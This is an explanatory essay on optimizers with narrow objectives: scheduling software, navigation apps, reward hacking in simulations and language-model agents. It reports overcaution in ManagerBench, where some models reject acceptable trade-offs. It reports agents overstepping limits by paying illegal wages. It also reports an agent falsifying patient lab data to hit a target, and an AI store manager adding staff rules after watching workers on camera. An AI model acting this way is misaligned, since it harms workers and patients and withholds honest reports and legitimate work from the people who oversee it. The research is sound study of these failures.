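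The case for acting from outside the company is strongest where the company gains from the harm. Overdorf and colleagues object that AI safety experts typically treat harmful objectives as design mistakes that providers will fix once they have the right tools. A provider may have chosen the objective deliberately, in which case better information about the harm won't be enough to change it. This argument doesn't show that any particular company is indifferent, but it does explain why someone might seek a speed bump rather than send the company feedback.

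### Putting scheduling law into software

Workers covered by Fair Workweek laws have an advantage over people on cut-through streets, because the law already prohibits some of the harm or puts a price on it. Lynn and colleagues studied what happens when employers rely on software to follow these laws. In 2022 and 2023 they interviewed 13 workers, seven scheduling managers, eight regulators, six lawyers who defend employers and four worker advocates. They also reviewed the websites of 38 scheduling products and found that 23 mentioned specific Fair Workweek provisions.

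Programmers need exact rules, and the employers' lawyers said that regulators explained the easy cases but left the hard ones open. For example, if a worker asks to go home early and still gets full pay, the software may record this as a change made by the employer, and the lawyers weren't sure whether that triggered predictability pay. The duty to offer hours to existing staff before hiring is also hard to program, because different parts of the software handle hiring and scheduling. Some regulators were vague on purpose, since precise guidance can show employers the loopholes. Vendors also have little reason to write special code for a small market, and one regulator doubted that any company would do it for a city like Hoboken.

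Software can follow the wording of a rule and still defeat its purpose. One regulator was helping developers with a rule that workers earn extra pay if they stay more than 15 minutes late. The developers had made waiving the pay the default, so a worker had to decline the waiver before the next screen offered the money. The regulator described this to Lynn and colleagues as "cheating."

Employers who trust the software can also get into trouble. One family that ran a franchise asked its corporate office to recommend a program to help with compliance. The family then had more violations than in all its previous years in business, and a regulator recalled the owner crying on the phone.

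### How managers bypass the software

Managers can get around the software even when it is correct. Regulators had seen managers choose whichever reason for a schedule change avoided the extra pay. The interviews are evidence that some managers falsify the reason, which employers' records alone can't show. Managers also told staff not to count on the posted schedule, which made the two weeks' notice useless without breaking the notice rule.

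Managers and workers often bypassed the scheduling software because it was easier to arrange shifts by phone, in group chats or on paper. One worker got a shift by walking into the manager's office while about 15 colleagues' requests were waiting in the app. Most of the laws require a worker's consent to a last-minute shift before it starts, but managers won't take a cook off the line to record consent in an app while customers are waiting. One manager's program marked shifts that were too close together with a small triangle, which she sometimes overlooked. She wished the program would block such shifts instead.

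Overriding a schedule can help workers or hurt them. Managers in the Gap trial overrode the software to make hours steadier, while late edits at the seven chains Kwon and Raman studied left workers with less notice. In both cases, the edits changed individual schedules but not the program's objective. If managers honestly recorded why they made each edit, employers could learn what the objective was missing. But when recording one reason costs money and recording another doesn't, managers have an incentive to record the second, so the records will be least reliable for the edits that matter most.

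### What enforcement records miss

Regulators have to judge compliance from records such as schedules and timesheets. Lynn and colleagues found that these often disagreed, names varied between systems and some entries had no times attached. Employers must also give workers a good-faith estimate of their hours. One regulator said she "never knew what to do with" these estimates, because the law didn't specify how far actual hours could differ from them.

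Other records document consent without showing how the employer got it. Seattle's law exempts employers from the extra pay for some schedule changes only if they talk one-to-one with the worker. Employers produced a signature beside a tick box, but workers never mentioned a conversation, so investigators had to look for text messages or take testimony.

Poor records could favour either side. A worker advocate said employers used missing data to argue that nobody had evidence against them. A regulator sometimes used it to settle a case quickly, because the employer couldn't prove that it had complied. Consent tick boxes could hurt honest employers too, because workers might later say they didn't remember consenting. One defence lawyer believed he had won smaller settlements by showing that his clients had tried to use compliance software.

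Lynn and colleagues interviewed no software developers, though two of the lawyers they spoke to also represented vendors. The regulators mostly described employers they had investigated, so the study is better evidence of how records go wrong than of how often they do. It recommends involving regulators, managers and workers before anyone writes the code. It also suggests an anonymous channel through which workers could tell a regulator, for example, that they had agreed to a change out of fear.

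Some researchers have tried to involve workers even earlier, when choosing the software's goals. Min Kyung Lee, who co-wrote the study, has worked on shift-scheduling algorithms designed to accommodate workers' well-being, and another team designed room-assignment software with hotel staff. Such projects can identify goals that a sales forecast leaves out. The employer still has to adopt those goals, and workers may disagree about them as much as Boston's parents did about school hours.

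### Reward reports

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) proposes a document that is updated throughout a system's use. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error to score highly on a reward function. A reward report covers what the system optimizes and why, whom it affects, how those people can contest its decisions and what events should prompt a review. It separates the measures in the reward from "oversight metrics", which people watch but the software doesn't optimize. A changelog records each revision and the reason for it.

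One of their examples is the invented history of a traffic controller at a freeway exit in Oakland, California. The controller recommends speeds and lanes to automated cars, and its reward at each moment is

r = 25 − |25 − v| − 0.1 Σᵢ max(1 − hᵢ, 0),

where v is the traffic's speed in metres per second and hᵢ is the gap, in seconds, between automated car i and the vehicle in front. The constant 25 encourages the controller to avoid collisions, because a crash ends the simulation and no more reward accumulates. The other terms penalize deviations from the desired speed and gaps of less than a second. Nothing in the reward concerns nearby streets.

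In the story, the controller goes into use in January 2021, and state transport officials agree to meet with the cities of Oakland and Berkeley every six weeks. In April the officials report that the controller is holding back diesel vehicles. They start tracking those vehicles but don't change the controller's reward, because accidents and drivers' complaints haven't increased. By May far fewer diesel vehicles are using the exit, and again nobody changes the controller.

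In June the cities call an emergency meeting because residents around neighbouring Emeryville complain about noise and fumes from diesel traffic. Officials consult the changelog and trace the problem to the controller. They set up a taskforce and add diesel drivers and nearby homeowners to the list of affected groups. When the log ends, the reward is unchanged and two remedies are under discussion: limiting diesel traffic on Emeryville's residential streets or retraining the controller.

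The log gives the officials an explanation, which Los Angeles never had when its residents complained about Waze. But it didn't help them foresee the harm, because their new metrics covered diesel traffic at the exit and not on the streets it moved to. Gilbert and colleagues invented these events, so the example shows how they expect a changelog to work but isn't evidence that real officials would use one so well. The cities in the example can also challenge the controller at a regular meeting, while Fremont had no such meeting with Google.

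### Noticed, recorded, believed, acted on

For information about a harm to change a system, someone must notice and record the harm, and people with the power to respond must believe the record and act on it.

| Example | Stage where it stopped | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about shifts too close together | Noticed | The manager sometimes overlooked the triangle |
| Real reason for a late shift change | Recorded | The manager could enter a different reason |
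| Connor's false reports | Believed | Other drivers' phones contradicted them |
| Forum requests about open, legal streets | Acted on | Editors could not restrict a legal route |
| Diesel complaints in the invented reward report | Acted on | The taskforce had not yet proposed a remedy |
| Fremont's turn bans and the Californian map edit | Passed all four in Waze | They changed constraints, not the objective |

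The table omits Leonia's plan for slower roads because the plan would bypass these stages by letting a town act without persuading the company. The town's earlier closures failed partly because state officials didn't believe that through traffic was the cause. Amazon's Soteria team got its findings to the company's leaders, who could have acted on them but refused. Boston's parents did get the new school hours withdrawn. They were complaining to the district that had chosen the objective, and it could still keep the old timetable.

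## Whether the lessons hold for more capable optimizers

A route planner searches a map by a fixed procedure, and meeting a warehouse quota depends on workers who get tired. A more capable optimizer might find ways to raise its score that its designer never considered. Researchers study this in simulations by giving weaker and stronger software the same flawed objective and measuring the outcome the designer wanted.

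### The car that never merges

Pan and colleagues, who sorted misspecified objectives into three types, published an early set of such experiments in 2022. They used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, in four simulated settings: road traffic, Covid-19 restrictions, insulin treatment and an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed rewards and trained neural networks of very different sizes on each. With five of the nine, larger networks did worse by the true objective. In four of those five, performance dropped suddenly because networks beyond a certain size behaved in a new way.

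In one traffic task, the software controls some of the cars joining a highway from a ramp. The designer wants short average commutes but rewards high average speed. Smaller neural networks merged the cars, which slowed the highway slightly, while larger ones stopped them on the ramp.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all 21 drive at 24 metres per second, so the average speed is 24. If it stops, the other 20 drive at 27, and the average is 20 × 27 ÷ 21, or about 25.7. The average is higher in the second case, even though one driver never leaves the ramp.

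Three of the four rewards that used the wrong measure caused a drop, including a Covid-19 reward that ignored the political downside of restrictions. The only reward with too narrow a scope also caused a drop, but only one of the four misweighted rewards did. Nine examples are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern agrees with the invented side-street example, where a poor estimate of the harm to residents was much better than none.

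These failures were hard to predict. In most of the tasks where Pan and colleagues checked, the flawed reward and the true objective were positively correlated, even after training. They also tested automatic detectors that compared a network's actions with those of a smaller network that people had judged acceptable. On the speed-reward merge, three detectors rated a bad network as more suspicious than an acceptable one 53%, 55% and 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

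Greater capability did not always cause harm. In the Atari game, larger networks flew the plane better and did well on both measures. All these networks are also far smaller than today's language models. The experiments are therefore evidence that a flawed objective can become more harmful as an optimizer improves, but they are not a basis for predicting how often this will happen.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

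*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) used the same traffic task to look for a remedy. When people drive normally, average speed is a sensible proxy because faster traffic means shorter commutes. This correlation fails when cars park on the ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore judge a proxy by how well it correlates with the true objective under a trusted policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). They call it reward hacking when optimizing the proxy does worse on the true objective than the trusted policy did.

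Their remedy subtracts a penalty for straying from the trusted policy:

maximize P(π) − λ√D(π, π₀), where λ = σ√(1 − r²).

Here P is the proxy reward earned by the new policy π, and D measures how much the situations and actions under π differ from those under the trusted policy π₀. Under π₀, r is the correlation between the proxy and the true objective, and σ measures how much the proxy reward varies. The penalty would be zero if the correlation were perfect.

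D rises steeply when something rare becomes common. Suppose cars spend 1% of their time stopped on the ramp under the trusted policy. If a new policy raises this share to 2% and changes nothing else, √D is about 0.1. If it raises the share to 50%, √D is about 4.9, and the penalty is 49 times as large as in the 2% case.

The table gives median scores under the true objective. Scores closer to zero are better, and the units differ between columns.

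| Training | Traffic | Covid-19 restrictions | Insulin treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with the penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True objective | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In traffic, optimizing the proxy alone gave a score 25 times as bad as the trusted policy's. Adding the penalty closed 84% of the gap between the trusted policy and a policy trained on the true objective. The figure was 86% for insulin but only 11% for Covid-19 restrictions, so the penalty prevented disastrous results more reliably than it produced good ones.

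Chatbot developers commonly penalize differences in individual actions instead. For insulin dosing, that approach did no better than the trusted policy. Even if each dose is only slightly smaller than usual, the patient's glucose can end up far outside the healthy range. The Chinese delivery deadlines also tightened in small steps, so a check that compared each month only with the one before would have found little wrong.

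Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that Laidlaw and colleagues set the strength of the penalty using the true score, which a real designer couldn't do. They also found that software trained with this earlier method still entered some situations that the trusted policy rarely or never produced. They instead train the software to do as well as possible under the worst reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. This achieved better worst-case scores than the earlier method, but the designer still has to estimate the correlation and supply a trusted policy.

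Another approach corrects the reward by asking people which of two outcomes they prefer. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) compare the software's behaviour under its current reward with that of a reference policy. They then adjust the reward, mainly by lowering it for behaviour that was wrongly scored highly. This usually needed fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, though on the highway merge its advantage over the other methods was not statistically significant. The preferences came from a program instead of people, and the program derived them all from the true objective, with some random error. The experiment therefore didn't test the method on conflicting preferences, such as those of the thousands of families in Boston's school district.

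For a navigation app, the trusted policy might be the traffic pattern before most drivers had the app. Staying close to it would have protected many side streets without anyone having to measure noise. But existing patterns can be unfair. Boston's old school timetable gave Black and Latino children more of the early starts, and a planner with a penalty for change would have tended to keep that disparity.

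### Language models with a target to meet

Companies have begun giving operational work to language models, the software behind chatbots. An agent is a language model that can also act, for example by running programs or setting a price. People can give it both its goal and its rules in ordinary words. A conventional scheduling program can't return a roster that breaks a constraint such as a minimum rest period, but an agent told to follow the same rule can still break it unless other software blocks the action.

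Ling, Han and Wang (2026) tested this with wages in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*. Agents made decisions over 30 rounds in a simulated labour market, with a labour-cost target that tightened every ten rounds. The legal minimum wage was 2,320 yuan, but the final target was 2,200, so an agent could meet it only by breaking the law. Under that target, five of the eight models paid illegal wages, in between 47% (o3-mini) and 100% (Qwen3-Max) of the last ten rounds. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-5 never did. No model broke the law in matching runs where the target stayed at its first level, which is good evidence that the stricter target caused the violations.

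The violations started abruptly, but the target also changed abruptly, and a more gradual change in the target might have led to a more gradual change in behaviour. A separate test with an investment limit gave a more surprising result. All eight models refused every time a user openly asked them to exceed the limit, but two of them exceeded the limit in more than 90% of cases when they had only a target for returns. An employer may therefore get unlawful behaviour from an agent without requesting it, much as warehouse workers skip safety steps that no manager told them to skip.

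*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 invented office tasks, five of them in logistics and industry. Each task set a performance target that conflicted with a legal, ethical or safety rule. In one, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but found only 30. MiniMax-M2.7 declared the laboratory results of the 25 ineligible patients data errors and overwrote them with values that qualified. Shift managers who record their own changes to a schedule as a worker's request falsify records in a similar way.

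Claude Opus 4.7 committed serious violations in none of its 80 runs and Grok 4.20 in 63%, with most models at 25% or above. The models don't seem to have broken the rules out of ignorance. When Li and colleagues later asked them to judge records of their own violations, every model that had committed any rated most of them as unethical. A panel of AI models scored the runs, and no person checked its verdicts.

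*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) gave models a choice between two management decisions. One met a business goal but harmed people, for example by injuring farm workers to raise a crop yield, and the other was safe but missed the goal. In a second set of questions, the only harm was to cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, so a sensible manager would accept it.

| Model | Avoided harming people | Accepted damage to objects |
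|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 7% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 85% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 13% |

The models agreed with people about how harmful each option was, so the low scores in the first column came from how the models weighed harm against the goal. The cautious models gave too much weight to avoiding harm. An agent that gives up a delivery to save an old chair would be of little use to a warehouse, and the owner might replace it with a less careful one.

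Pan and colleagues' finding that larger networks did more harm doesn't hold consistently for language models. In Ling and colleagues' main test, GPT-5.4 broke rules in 11% of its actions, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini did so in about a quarter. Li and colleagues found the reverse for two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss, with violation rates of 36% for the larger and 29% for the smaller. When they compared nine models with their predecessors, violations fell in five product families and rose in four, including from 6% to 21% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. A stronger language model may be better at finding a loophole, but its developer may also have trained it more heavily not to exploit it.

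### Rosters and a shop in San Francisco

Language models could make it easier to change a scheduling objective. *StaffPro* (Maritan, 2025) describes a research agent that accepts staffing goals in ordinary language and uses workers' comments to keep updating its estimates of their skills and preferences. A cook could tell such a system that she needs the same mornings every week, but her employer would still decide how much weight to give that.

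Better tools can still have narrow objectives. *LLM-Enhanced, Data-Driven Personalized and Equitable Clinician Scheduling* (2025) combines conventional optimization with a language model that helps predict clinicians' availability. The system achieved full coverage and divided shift types more fairly, but the paper left effects on clinicians' well-being and fatigue for later research. *MAPLE* (2026) includes a test in which software must plan a week for 38 nurses while the instructions keep changing. One update gives fairness more weight after an imagined staff survey, which is the kind of correction shift workers have wanted. Yet the instructions also call for reporting disruption to the roster "only as a diagnostic", so moving a nurse's shift carries no penalty in itself.

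Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, has put an AI agent in charge of staff. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners gave the agent, Luna, $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna hired employees and made mistakes with their schedules. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, Luna also watched them through security cameras and added stricter phone rules to the staff handbook after one used a phone during a slow hour. Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, the company behind the shop, called this "dystopian".

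In August 2026 Luna, an AI store manager in San Francisco, recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote and needed a reminder. Humans reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). Many human managers would have dismissed the worker too. *לראשונה* (ynet, 2026) reports that other employees described working under an AI agent as nauseating and disgusting.

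Andon Labs itself employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay, which removes some of the ways a profit goal could hurt them. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to promote its owner. One small shop with such protections can't show what AI agents would do to hours or pay at a large chain.

### The case for the analogy

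*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares a well-known list of AI safety problems with real failures. The list defines an accident as a case where a designer had an objective in mind but the system produced harmful, unexpected results. The paper argues that this definition misses much of what goes wrong. In 2018, for example, an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona while its operator looked at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did, and federal investigators blamed the company's safety culture.

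IBM's cancer adviser, Watson, is an example of a weak proxy. Privacy law kept its developers from using patient records, so they relied on guidelines and journal articles. When doctors revised lung cancer treatment because of a new drug that only four lung cancer patients had tried, Watson's recommendations didn't change.

Everyday optimizers fail in similar ways. A navigation app's objective leaves out the residents of side streets, and average highway speed leaves out the delay of drivers waiting on the ramp. Delivery times were a reasonable guide to how long a trip takes until riders were penalized for being late. Correction is also slow. Leonia spent more than four years trying to close its streets and failed. These problems don't depend on the kind of software, which is the main reason to expect them in more capable systems.

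### When the owner is satisfied

Critics of the analogy can answer that most of this software did what its owner wanted. Navigation companies wanted satisfied drivers, and Amazon's leaders knew about the injury findings when they turned down the proposals. On this view, the fault lies in companies' incentives and the weak position of the people affected. Raji and Dobbe largely agree, writing that owners sometimes set priorities "in knowing direct opposition to the well-being of other, less influential actors". Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes a related complaint about the International AI Safety Report.

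The objection doesn't fit every case. Louisville's school district wanted children to arrive on time, and Gap wanted the sales that its scheduling system was apparently losing. Laboratory work also has the problem, because even in a simulation somebody has to decide whose wants define success. In the insulin simulation, Pan and colleagues treat the cost of treatment as the true objective and health risk as the flawed proxy, because a poor patient may need the cheapest plan. Laidlaw and colleagues reverse these roles.

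Where the objection does hold, better methods for telling software what its owner wants won't help the people on the side street, and a stronger optimizer that obeyed its owner perfectly could make their situation worse. The useful lesson is then about law and bargaining power. People outside the company need some way to limit the objective or make the company pay for the harm, as scheduling laws do. In Ling and colleagues' wage test, an agent that pays the minimum wage misses its employer's target, so the employer might call it defective while the worker would call it safe. Developers have to decide which of them the agent should satisfy, unless a law settles the question.

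### Who resisted correction

Some AI safety researchers fear that an advanced system might prevent people from changing its objective or switching it off. The everyday cases don't support this fear, because harmful systems stayed in use only where their owners had decided to keep them. Meituan added eight minutes to its deadlines within about a day of the magazine report, and Amazon paused its warnings for slowness when it chose to.

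Software can still make correction harder without resisting it. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) draws on interviews with people whose work an AI system assigns or directs. They had to justify departing from its recommendations but not following them. One said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". A manager in that position has a good reason not to override the software, even with full power to do so. The systems had also displaced some of the conversations through which staff used to learn and to correct mistakes.

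The cases are not evidence about whether a machine would fight its own shutdown. They do suggest that an off switch protects people only if the person who controls it hears about the harm and has a reason to act. This matters more when a system acts quickly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's safe method of revising an objective works only if the world changes slowly enough for people to react. Luna rewrote a staff rule after watching one employee, while a town council may need a year to study one street.

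### Cases chosen because they went wrong

Critics can also object that the cases were picked because they went wrong. That is true of the case reports, so they can't show how often a narrow objective does harm. The objection applies less to the Shift Project's surveys or to Google's experiment, which made traffic slightly faster. Pan and colleagues also reported the four flawed rewards that did no damage.

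The tests of language models also have a selection problem. Li and colleagues deliberately built loopholes into some of their tasks, Ling and colleagues set a final wage target that no lawful employer could meet, and Simhi and colleagues' main results leave out kinds of scenario that people had judged only mildly harmful. As Li and colleagues say, a violation rate of 63% in such a test does not estimate how often violations happen in an ordinary office.

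Comparisons within a test are a much safer basis for conclusions. The same agents paid legal wages under a fixed target and illegal wages under a stricter one, and that difference doesn't depend on how typical the situation is.

### Systems with no aims of their own

A route planner returns a route and stops. It makes no plans about its own future and has no use for money or influence. Much of the concern about advanced AI is about systems that might acquire aims nobody gave them, and we can't learn whether that will happen from congestion on side streets. The language-model tests can't settle the question either, because the agents that broke rules were pursuing assigned targets.

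But harm doesn't require such aims. Pan and colleagues' networks were rewarded only for speed, and they still left a car on the ramp. This objection therefore doesn't undermine lessons about whose interests an objective omits or when a proxy stops working.

The agent in the clinical trial task could also edit the patient files that determined whether it had met its target. The older software mostly didn't pose this danger. Waze couldn't alter a resident's count of passing cars, and when shift records were false, a person had usually falsified them. An employer who gives an agent control of both the roster and the record of why shifts changed would be trusting it to report its own violations. Workers' own copies of their schedules, or a separate log that the agent can't edit, would give an inspector something to compare with the agent's account.
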